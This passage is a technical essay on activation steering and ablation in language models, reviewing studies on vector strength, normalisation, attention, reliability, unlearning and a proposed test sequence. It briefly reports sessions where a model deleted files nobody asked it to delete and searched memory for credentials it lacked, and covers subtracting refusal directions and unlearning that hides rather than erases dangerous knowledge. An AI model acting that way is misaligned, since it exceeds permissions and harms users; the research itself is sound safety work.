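One proposed explanation is that a network with many concepts in superposition has to suppress the interference between them, so it would also suppress small artificial pushes, except along directions it uses. The experiments show that small pushes have little effect, but they don't test this explanation, and other kinds of robustness could produce the same result.

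The obvious remedy is to add the vector at a larger strength. The same damping may also weaken ablation, which has no strength setting to increase. If the projection on a direction is usually small, removing it may change the activations too little to affect behaviour, even though the model responds to larger changes. This may be one reason why, in the forum study of "silencing" described earlier, subtracting large multiples of a direction reduced behaviours that ablation did not change.

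### Pushes large enough to drown the input

Large added vectors fail for a different reason. Each attention and MLP step reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, which has been divided by a measure of its length. If an added vector makes the activation longer, everything that was already there shrinks in that copy.

If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and k times as long, the new activation is √(1 + k²) times as long as the old one. After normalisation, the original content is therefore 1/√(1 + k²) of the size it would have been without the added vector.

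| Length of the added vector, relative to the activation | Size of the original content after normalisation | Size of the added vector after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 45% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 45% | 89% |
| 10 | 10% | over 99% |

Doubling the added vector from one to two activation lengths raises its size only from 71 to 89 per cent of the normalised activation's length, but cuts the original content from 71 to 45 per cent. (The squares of each pair of percentages add up to 1.) Beyond this point, lengthening the vector further mostly destroys information about the prompt. The experiments on derailed answers and on unknown entities in Gemma used vectors this long.

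One remedy is to rotate the activation towards the added vector's direction without changing the activation's length. Experiments on seven models give this some support. Linear probes detected concepts about as well from an activation's direction alone as from the whole activation, and barely better than chance from its length alone. But at large angles, rotation harmed the models' text more than an edit that reached the same angle and let the activation grow, possibly because rotation shrinks the original content while later layers' outputs stay roughly their usual size and outweigh it.

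Ablation has the opposite problem, in a much milder form, because normalisation enlarges whatever remains. After the last layer of Llama 3.2 3B, activations for harmful requests had an average cosine of 0.32 with the removed direction. At that cosine, the rest of the activation grows by less than 6 per cent. The effect is serious only when one direction accounts for most of the activation, such as at a cosine of 0.9, where the rest would more than double.

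### How much steering a model can take

There may be a usable range of steering strengths between those too weak to change the behaviour and those that ruin the text. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured this range for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and making up facts, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the drop in accuracy on three tests of knowledge and common sense within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The drop had to stay within the limit even at the pessimistic end of its confidence interval. Raj then fixed each setting and tested it on new questions.

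With four models, seven behaviours and two signs (adding or subtracting), there were 56 cases.

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases in which any steering met the limit | Of these, cases that passed again on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Under the tightest limit, the behaviour still changed in 23 of the 24 cases, so the failures came almost entirely from lost accuracy. Some of these failures may be sampling noise, because even a test of 1,500 questions can't measure a 1-point loss precisely.

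The settings chosen to meet the 3-point limit on three tests still weakened other abilities. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, though with only 64 questions, most of the individual drops were within the margin of error. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and this effect was larger at greater strengths.

The vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12 percentage points, so the vectors themselves were not the problem. Random vectors had almost no effect, whether they had the same length or disturbed the models' answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount.

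These results all come from questions with two possible answers. When the models wrote freely, adding and subtracting the vector often had unequal effects on the text, which a language model scored from 0 to 4.

| | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Made-up facts | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy behaved as intended. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered refusal, but adding it didn't raise refusal, and pushing in either direction made the models invent more. These are signs of the curvature described earlier, where two opposite edits move a score the same way. In the refusal row, half the difference between the steered scores is 0.13, and their average is 0.24 below the unsteered score, so the curvature is the larger term. The pattern is only suggestive, because each behaviour was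 tested on 24 prompts and the scores weren't checked against human ratings. Still, a researcher who tested refusal this way would conclude that removing the direction works and adding it fails, even though adding it had worked on two-choice questions.

### Where attention puts the vector to use

The right strength at the wrong layer or token can still do nothing. To see why, it helps to split an attention head into two parts. One part, usually called the QK circuit, decides where to look: it compares the current token i with each earlier token j and turns the scores into weights p_ij that sum to 1. The other, the OV circuit, decides what to copy from each token. In simplified form,

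score_ij = h_i·(A h_j), and output_i = Σ p_ij B h_j, summed over tokens j,

where A and B are matrices learned in training.

Now add αv to every token. The copying part gives Σ p_ij B(h_j + αv) = Σ p_ij B h_j + αBv. Since the weights sum to 1, the head's output gains the same term, αBv, wherever the head looks. The scores gain three terms, but two of them are the same for every token j, and the step that turns scores into weights ignores anything all the scores share. Only αv·(A h_j) can move the head's attention, and it can only favour tokens that already differ from the rest. (This leaves out normalisation and the head's information about the order of the tokens.)

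Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that refusal steering works mainly through copying. They tested both adding and subtracting the steering vector in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They blocked one route at a time by holding part of the steered run at its values from an unsteered run.

| What they blocked | Average loss of the steering effect |
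|---|---|
| All changes in where heads look | 8.8% |
| All changes in what heads copy | 64% |
| Only the vector's own contribution to what heads copy | 47% |
| Only the vector's own contribution to the MLP steps' inputs | 45% |

The losses overlap, so they don't add up to 100 per cent. Cheng and colleagues also compared vectors computed by different methods and found that they worked through largely the same connections, even though the cosine similarity between the vectors was only 0.10 to 0.42. About a tenth of the connections after the edited layer carried 85 per cent of the effect, and a vector added after those connections could not act through them.

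This division suggests another way for removal to work where addition fails. Suppose a head locates a name by attending to the token with the highest projection on u, which is 5 at the name and 0 elsewhere. Ablating u everywhere sets all the projections to 0, so the head can't locate the name. On an input where every projection starts at 0, adding 5u everywhere raises them all to 5, so the head still can't distinguish one token from the others. To start the behaviour, a researcher would have to add the vector only at the right token. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this case, because they studied one behaviour, at a layer already known to suit it.

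A vector added at only one token can have little effect on later tokens. If a later token gives the edited one 5 per cent of its attention, it receives 5 per cent of αBv. This may help explain why the strong push for unknown entities in Gemma had much less effect at a single token than at many. Ablation at one token can also be weak, but it is easy to ablate at every token instead.

No single layer suits every model. Raj found that the best layers were 11 to 16 out of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, but 17 to 19 out of 28 in Qwen, and they also differed a little between behaviours. Because the best layer varies, researchers usually search for it, and a failed addition test at one layer is weak evidence.

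### Vectors from the wrong moment

The activations used to compute the vector matter as much as the place where it is added. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the source of the vector and kept the method of adding it fixed. They tried to make three chat models mention a topic, take on a style or personality, refuse, or state nonsense. Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 47.6 per cent of the time, compared with 19.8 per cent for vectors averaged from activations over answers that showed the behaviour.

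Ye and colleagues conclude that a vector steers best when it is taken from the model's activations just before the behaviour. After the model has written "small" as the opposite of "big", its activations contain the answer, but it has already finished finding the opposite. Vectors averaged over whole answers can still work for a style, because a model writing in that style is also about to continue in it. When the researchers removed the part of these averaged vectors along a direction computed just before the behaviour, the success rate fell by 3 to 22 percentage points.

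Their remedy was to subtract what activations just before any answer have in common. They recorded the activation at the end of a full prompt, with the instruction and some examples, then again with only the final question and the opening words of the reply. Averaging the differences gave vectors with success rates of 55 to 86 per cent in the three models, compared with 35 to 60 per cent for ordinary difference-in-means vectors. These rates are somewhat inflated because each is the best result across many layers and strengths.

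The study didn't test ablation, but removing a vector that records a finished behaviour probably has little effect, too. That may be why ablating the five directions for instructed refusal did so little in Llama.

### Prompts on which the vector backfires

On some prompts, even a well-made vector can push the model away from the intended behaviour. Tan and colleagues had found by 2024 that the effect of steering varied widely between prompts and that some behaviours hardly responded (recounted in Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). To find out why, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*) computed a vector for each of 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and added each vector inside the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat.

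Steering shifted answers in the intended direction on average, but on about a third of the questions it made the intended answer less likely relative to the other one. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

The first-order formula for addition, α(g·u), gives a simple model of these rates, because the slope g·u differs between prompts. Suppose the slopes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If their mean is 1.9, about 3 per cent of prompts have a negative slope and move the wrong way. If the mean is 0.43, about a third do, and if it is zero, half do. Raising α makes the shifts larger in both directions but doesn't change how many prompts move each way.

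Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two answers overlapped little along the vector. Changing the style of the training prompts didn't help much. Seven styles produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but the vectors worked about equally well on average and tended to fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes in a thesis that one fixed shift is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along a single line.

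A vector may also have less effect on subjects other than the one it was built from. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, and vice versa. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases. But in the nine cases where the vector had clearly worked on its original subject, its effect on the new subject was typically less than half as large.

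Whether an added vector takes effect also depends on the model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors, which are task directions computed from worked examples. The tests covered 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating words, and many open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The study measured how often adding a vector to a prompt without examples achieved at least 90 per cent of the model's accuracy with five examples. With the default settings and the best layer, this happened in 20 per cent of model and task combinations. Searching over the vector's strength and the attention heads that make it up raised this to 52 per cent. Some models did not respond at any layer, and the researchers found no feature of the models' design that explained the differences.

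By the same first-order reasoning, ablation can also backfire. Its effect is about −(h·u)(g·u), which has the wrong sign when exactly one of the two factors does. None of these studies measured how often that happens, though it was rare in the experiment on derailed answers.

### States that no prompt produces

An added vector may also put the model in a state it never enters on its own. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a version of this. A model accepts only finitely many prompts, so its ordinary activations at a given layer are a finite set of points in a continuous space. The paper shows that, for a model with typical trained weights, a steered activation has zero probability of landing exactly on one of these points.

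The proof must account for a difference-in-means vector coming from the same weights as the activations. For any two prompts, it uses the squared distance between the steered activation on one and the natural activation on the other. This distance is an analytic function of the weights, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. Even a vector chosen to produce a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

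The theorem concerns only exact matches. It would hold even for an added vector a millionth of a unit long, which would have no visible effect, so it can't explain why some vectors work and others don't. The same argument should apply to ablation, since an ordinary activation will almost never have a projection of exactly zero.

On three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, Mishra and colleagues tried every possible token to find a prompt that would reproduce a given activation. The search recovered the original prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token for steered ones, whether the researchers had added a personality vector or subtracted a refusal vector. The natural activations closest to the steered ones usually came from the original prompt, so steering had not moved the model close to the state of some other prompt of the same length. Putting up to 64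 worked examples before the prompt moved the activations further from the steered ones, even when the examples changed the behaviour much as steering did.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) asked whether a steering vector's effects depend on its being unnaturally large. They started from prompts whose worked examples had shuffled answers, so the examples no longer showed the task. Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English words into Spanish. For comparison, the researchers copied in the last token's activations from a correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. The table gives each edit's effect on the right answer's score as a fraction of the gain from this copying.

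| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the activation from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Add the function vector at its working strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At natural size, even the correct activation had no effect, presumably because later layers were still using information about the shuffled examples from the other tokens. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same large size, including one for a different task, worked slightly better than the intended one, so the effect wasn't very specific to that vector. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and layer in each model, and chose them because steering worked there.

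In another case, they found that a natural-sized addition was enough to change the model's behaviour. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the state after each one. One part of the state depended on the order of the moves. At the token for the current state, they added the difference between the average activations for the two values of that part, without changing the written text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model then applied the next move to the altered state 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

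The difference is probably that training had put all the information about the state at one token, where the next step would read it. An added vector of natural size can work if it reaches the place where the model reads the information. In ordinary tasks, the practical remedies are to edit more layers and tokens or to use an unnaturally large vector, though the large vector brings back the problem of drowned content. Ablation avoids this problem because it only removes information.

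### Models that return to the task

An added vector can also take effect and then lose that effect partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things while adding an unrelated SAE direction at every token of the reply. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability and added a direction for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation, although the researchers were still adding the vector.

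Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of steered replies, compared with less than 1 per cent for the four smaller models. There were no restarts in 7,892 replies without steering. The count includes only explicit restarts and leaves out silent recoveries, which could be more common.

A model may need only to read off-topic text to restart its answer. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it restarted 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, more often than the steered model did in a comparable test. About 95 per cent of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. The vector therefore seems to interfere with recovery, and a model can correct the text without detecting the edit in its activations.

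It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after the restart, while it is still being steered. The researchers measured how well it did so after different openings. It scored 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as the corrected text, and 54.5 after its own correction. Having relevant text to continue therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may occur because the words of the correction are especially helpful context, or because something inside the model counteracts the vector.

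There is some evidence for internal causes. Researchers selected 26 SAE features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Setting these features to zero modestly lowered the rate of successful restarts, from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while zeroing random features didn't lower it.

Restarts were most common when the push was slightly weaker than the researchers' standard strength. Pushes weaker than that caused too little drift to correct. Stronger pushes led to repetition, so they can prevent recovery only by damaging the text. Prompts matter more than the strength of the push, since telling the large model to stop and get back on track when it went off topic raised successful restarts from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent.

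At these rates, recovery explains few of the cases where adding a vector fails, at least in the models tested. It may also be specific to vectors unrelated to the question, since a reply that is merely more polite or more cautious contains less to correct. The known form of recovery after ablation is self-repair, which happens inside the network without the model commenting on it in the text. But if reading an off-topic passage is enough to trigger a restart, a model could also correct itself after an ablation that visibly spoiled its answer.

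## Can a control method rely on ablation evidence alone?

A control method can rely on ablation evidence alone only if the method is that same ablation, its purpose is to suppress a behaviour, and it is used on inputs like those in the test. Even then, its side effects need to be measured separately. An ablation result is weak evidence at best that a method can induce a behaviour, turn it up or down, or remove an ability altogether.

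### Suppressing a behaviour

Ablation evidence is most useful when the goal is to suppress a behaviour, because the test and the control method are the same edit. If ablating a direction cuts a behaviour from 60 to 5 per cent of replies, the same edit should do about as well on new inputs of the same kind, whether or not adding the direction can produce the behaviour.

A drop in a behaviour after ablation doesn't show what the model does instead, or whether the edit suppressed what the feature's label describes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. One feature was automatically labelled "references to coffee", but it activated on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers pushed this feature strongly negative and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used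 words like "casket". A test using only sentences about coffee would have missed this. The researchers chose their examples by hand, so the examples show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

Ablation also changes activations that were causing no trouble. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a gentler edit on three chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Their direction u is the mean activation when a model answers as its usual assistant self, minus the mean when it plays one of many characters, such as a ghost or a bard. In conversations with distressed users, or about the model's own nature, the projection on u tended to fall and the replies could become bizarre or harmful. The researchers kept the projection within its normal range, an edit they call activation capping. If m is the bottom of that range, the edit is

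h' = h + max(0, m − h·u)u.

If the minimum projection m is 3, capping raises a projection of 1 to 3 and leaves a projection of 5 unchanged, whereas ablation would set both to zero. Capping reduced the harmful and bizarre replies without lowering the models' capabilities. Ablating the same direction would have been wrong because the aim was to keep the projection from falling below m.

### Inducing a behaviour

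A feature chosen for its ablation result can do harm when turned up. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for SAE features that start translation in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. In each model they found 22 features that were often active in all four language combinations. They set each feature to zero or doubled it at the last token of the prompt, on 862 texts per combination. Doubling a feature adds exactly as much of it as zeroing removes. The table gives the range of changes in COMET, an automatic score for translation quality, across the four combinations.

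| Feature | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, layer 12, number 273 | −19.7 to −10.5 | −6.4 to −1.4 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, number 2456 | −4.2 to −3.3 | +0.6 to +2.2 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, number 348 | −12.1 to +3.0 | −19.7 to −2.0 |
| Gemma 2, layer 10, number 5717 | −5.9 to −0.5 | +2.3 to +5.2 |

In Gemma 3, setting feature 273 to zero did by far the most damage, so a researcher with only ablation results would have picked it as the control. Doubling it also made the translations worse. Both edits may do harm because later layers depend on the feature being near its usual value. Feature 2456 was the useful control, although zeroing it did less than a quarter as much damage on average. Nguyen and colleagues tested each model's best feature in 23 language combinations, and doubling it improved the score in all 23 for Gemma 2 and in 22 for Gemma 3.

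Every prompt in this experiment already asked for a translation, so doubling the feature strengthened a behaviour that was already under way. The experiment doesn't show that the feature could induce a model to translate without being asked.

Research on persona vectors directly tests whether adding a representation produces a behaviour. Chen and colleagues introduced these vectors for character traits in 2025. They give a model the same questions under instructions that bring out a trait and under instructions that bring out its opposite, then take the difference between the mean activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) added such vectors to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for three traits that included sycophancy. A language model scored the replies out of 100 for the trait and for coherence. When they weakened the vectors until the replies were as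 coherent as those produced by a prompt, the average trait scores were 29, 30 and 35, compared with 92, 96 and 72 for the prompt. Allowing coherence to fall to 80 raised the vectors' scores to 46, 50 and 75. The vectors can therefore induce the traits, but with a considerable loss of quality.

Anthropic steered early versions of Claude Mythos Preview both towards and away from persona vectors, and reported the results in the model's system card. The researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. They cut each session off just before that action and let the model continue while they steered it. Steering towards the "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" vectors led to more deliberation and fewer destructive actions than steering away from them.

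In unedited sessions, the same vectors were less active just before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think, which is consistent with this result. This makes it less likely that the steering effect came only from unnatural activations. However, Anthropic's chart gives only the difference between the two steering interventions, so one of them may account for most of the effect.

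### Adjusting a behaviour's strength

Ablation measures the behaviour only when the projection is set to zero. Adjusting the behaviour by degrees requires measurements across the whole range from the weakest setting to the strongest, because the effect may reverse as the setting increases. For the two useful translation features, quality usually peaked at two to three times the natural value, then levelled off or fell.

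Strengthening a feature can also produce an unintended output before the intended one. Ronge and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to continue "My favorite sport is" while they turned up a tennis feature. The unedited model wrote about baseball. It wrote about soccer at a coefficient of 1 and about tennis only at 2. This result comes from a single prompt, but a removal test could not have revealed the problem.

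Anthropic found a feature in Claude Mythos Preview, representing unsafe and risky code, that reduced an unwanted action whether it was strengthened or weakened. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it lacked. Weakening the feature led the model to continue the task by ordinary means without considering the search. Moderately strengthening it also reduced the searching, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other sessions, strengthening the feature moderately made the unwanted action more common, while strengthening it further made the action rarer.

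According to Anthropic, the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, and the disapproval outweighs the action at high strength. A researcher who tested only removal would see the action become rarer and might conclude that raising the feature is dangerous. In this session, however, raising it moderately produced a refusal.

### Removing a capability

An edit may stop a model from doing something in its replies without removing the underlying ability. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026), researchers suppressed features specific to a language in Gemma 3 and measured how well the model could produce, understand and translate that language. Ablating one French feature stopped the model from producing French, but its comprehension of French and its performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, remained intact.

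That edit succeeds, with few apparent side effects, if the goal is an assistant that never replies in French, but it fails if the goal is a model that doesn't know French. A test that counted only French replies would have missed the difference. The paper concludes that edits to SAE features change what a model tends to write, not what it knows. That conclusion is broad for an experiment that suppressed language features, since comprehension may depend on other features that the edit left alone. But the result does show that a model that stops producing an output hasn't necessarily lost the ability behind it.

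In *LangFIR* (2026), adding features specific to a language made Gemma 3 1B reply in that language about 63 per cent of the time, and as few as two features worked well. Adding them at intermediate strengths gave the best balance between switching the language and preserving translation quality. A feature that can switch French on and off is well suited to controlling the language of a reply, but the model may store its knowledge of French elsewhere.

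Removing factual knowledge has required stronger edits than setting features to zero. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), zeroing features was ineffective at removing biology knowledge from small Gemma models, so the researchers had to set them to negative values. *CRISP* (2026) instead changes the model's weights to make the suppression last. It outperformed earlier methods on tests of dangerous knowledge in two models while preserving their general abilities. But it still suppresses features, so good scores on those tests don't settle whether the knowledge is gone. Suppressed behaviour can return. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning had mostly hidden knowledge without erasing it.

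### Is steering better than asking?

A method for inducing a behaviour also has to compete with simply asking for it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared the two in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to work 500 different concepts into replies to ordinary instructions. A language model scored every reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

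3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three is zero. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one with 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing, so a method can't make up for ruined text by mentioning the concept more. The researchers also measured how well each method detected the concepts.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
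| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered far better than the other methods, and the probe steered worse than the SAE feature even though it was far better at detection. The benchmark tests only induction, so the low score for difference-in-means vectors isn't evidence against ablating them to suppress a behaviour. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the concepts, which come from labels of SAE features, are often very narrow, and that the test prompts were sampled rather than designed for the concepts.

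Steering has improved since. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt changes the activations of some tokens strongly and those of others hardly at all. They trained an edit to imitate this, with a separate vector at every layer and a strength that depends on the token. It scored higher than prompting on the same benchmark, by 0.871 to 0.731 in the smaller Gemma model and by 1.120 to 1.075 in the larger one.

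That lead disappears when more side effects are counted. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models and also tested knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and appropriate refusal. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without causing larger side effects overall. The result depends partly on how one weights the kinds of harm, so a user who cares about only one might rank the methods differently.

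Steering does better than prompting on some tasks. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) filtered a mean difference to keep the directions along which the target concept varied more than other concepts did. In three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, prompting again did best at inserting AxBench's concepts, scoring about 1.0 against 0.8. The new vectors did better on other tasks. In Gemma 2 9B, they beat prompting by 92 to 72 on truthfulness, 82 to 70 on personality traits and 89 to 77 on emotions. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the researchers tuned its settings for each concept but used only a short instruction as the prompt.

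All of these results concern edits that add something. So if a direction has an excellent ablation result but no addition test, we have no evidence yet that adding it would work as well as a sentence in the prompt.

### After further training

An edit that works on one version of a model may not work on the next. Anthropic tried to explain how Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour had changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during this stage. It also found no clear relationship between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in its activity.

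A developer therefore can't check an old control just by confirming that its feature is still active on the same inputs, because the feature may be equally active but now do something else. Anthropic doesn't report how many features changed or by how much, so the size of the risk is unclear, but repeating the test takes little compute compared with training the model.

### Does it matter whether the model uses the representation?

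If an edit reliably produces the right behaviour and its side effects are acceptable, someone who needs a working control may reasonably ask why it matters how the model normally uses the edited direction. Ronge and colleagues lean towards this view. They found SAE features to be very sensitive to layer, strength and context, and so argue that the field should put reliable prediction and control of outputs ahead of interpreting internal representations.

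Heyman and Vandeputte trained one version of their edit to reproduce the activations that a prompt causes, and another only to make the desired reply more likely. On formatting instructions in four models, single-layer edits trained only on the replies succeeded 55 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 48 per cent for those trained to reproduce the activations. For these instructions, an edit worked better when it didn't have to copy the model's own way of following them.

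An effect is known to be reliable only on the kind of input someone has tested. If a method fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and n = 300 this is about 5 per cent, so 300 tests without a failure are good evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such inputs fail. They are no evidence about other kinds of input, although knowing how an edit works can give some idea of what will happen on those.

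This reply has modest support. On personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte's imitating edits generally did better than those trained on replies alone. A May 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points out that two features can be active on the same prompt but feed into different later features, so that only one affects the output. Information about those connections slightly improved a language model's predictions of which feature would steer. However, a direct steering test would show which one does for any prompt that can be tried in advance.

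Feature 273 in Gemma 3 is the best argument against the opposing view that a control should rest on evidence that the model uses the representation, such as a large effect from swap removal or rescue at natural values. Translation collapses when the feature is removed, so the model evidently depends on it, but the feature is useless for improving translation. Evidence of use also comes from a limited set of inputs, and further training can make it out of date.

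If ablation reliably suppresses a low-stakes behaviour, that seems to be enough when the model is fixed and people continue to check its replies. Evidence that the model uses the representation is worth the extra work when a failure would be serious or when nobody can sample the inputs in advance, but it can't replace a test of the edit that will actually run.

### A test sequence

The following order puts the cheap tests first, so that a bad method fails early.

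1. Run matched edits. Apply installation and swap removal to the same pairs of inputs, at the same layers and tokens, and then test the exact edit intended for use.
2. Begin with natural values. Raise the strength only if these have too little effect, and record how far outside the natural range the edit has to go.
3. Repeat the edit with random directions of the same length, in the same places.
4. Measure the capability cost at the strength intended for use, against a limit chosen beforehand. Include abilities close to the target, such as understanding French if the edit is meant to stop the model from writing it.
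5. Fix every setting, then test on fresh prompts that differ in subject, style and language.
6. Repeat the whole sequence after any retraining, with the old direction and with a newly computed one.

The tests a control method must pass depend on its use. A method for suppressing a behaviour can be good even if adding the representation doesn't produce that behaviour, and a method for inducing a behaviour can do well even if removing the representation has no effect. A method that lets users adjust a behaviour's strength has to pass at several settings, including the weakest and strongest available. If the goal is to remove a capability, researchers need to test for it in many forms, not just in the model's usual replies.

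For step 3, suppose none of 100 random directions matches the chosen one. If the chosen direction were no better than random, it would come first among the 101 only about 1 per cent of the time. Anthropic also used control vectors from pairs of sentences with an irrelevant contrast, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. These are a fairer comparison than random directions in one respect, because they come from differences between real texts, like the vectors under test.

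Step 5 catches problems that a good score on the original prompts can hide. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts and kept it fixed for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. In Gemma 2 2B, difference-in-means vectors raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. But relevance fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, while fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. Someone who measured only the concept score would have concluded that the method worked equally well in the other languages.

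The examples used to compute a vector can cause a similar problem. When Xenos and colleagues took about 90 per cent of their examples from a single topic, the steering score of an unfiltered mean-based vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector now pointed mostly along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. Their filtered vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the topic direction and scored 0.543. An ablation test on prompts about the same topic might not reveal that a vector mixes the topic with the behaviour, because removing the topic could also disrupt the behaviour.

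### A good ablation result and a bad control

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants its assistant to admit more often that it doesn't know an answer. A researcher collects 200 pairs of questions, each with a hard question the model usually gets wrong and a similar easy one it usually gets right. The unedited model admits ignorance on 120 of the hard questions and 10 of the easy ones.

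She computes the difference-in-means direction between the two groups. Ablating it at every layer and token cuts admissions on the hard questions from 120 to 15, while ablating any of 100 random directions leaves at least 110. The ablation result is strong and specific. She proposes adding the direction to the activations during every reply.

The natural difference between the groups is 120 − 10 = 110 admissions. Swap removal lowers admissions on the hard questions from 120 to 32, which eliminates 88/110 = 0.80 of the difference. Installing the direction at its natural value raises admissions on the easy questions from 10 to 21, which produces only 11/110 = 0.10 of the difference.

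She therefore adds it at four times the natural difference. Admissions on the hard questions rise to 170, compared with 138 for the best of 100 random vectors of the same length. The addition seems to work, but it does badly on the remaining tests.

| Test, with 200 questions each | Unedited | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions on the original hard questions | 120 | 170 |
| Correct answers to the easy questions | 180 | 104 |
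| Admissions on hard questions about new subjects | 118 | 126 |

The vector makes the model decline many questions it could have answered. If 900 of every 1,000 user questions are easy and 100 are hard, the company would gain 25 admissions of ignorance on the hard questions and lose 342 correct answers to the easy ones. If the questions were about new subjects, it would gain only 4 admissions. The company should reject the method without waiting for the retraining test and try an instruction in the prompt instead.
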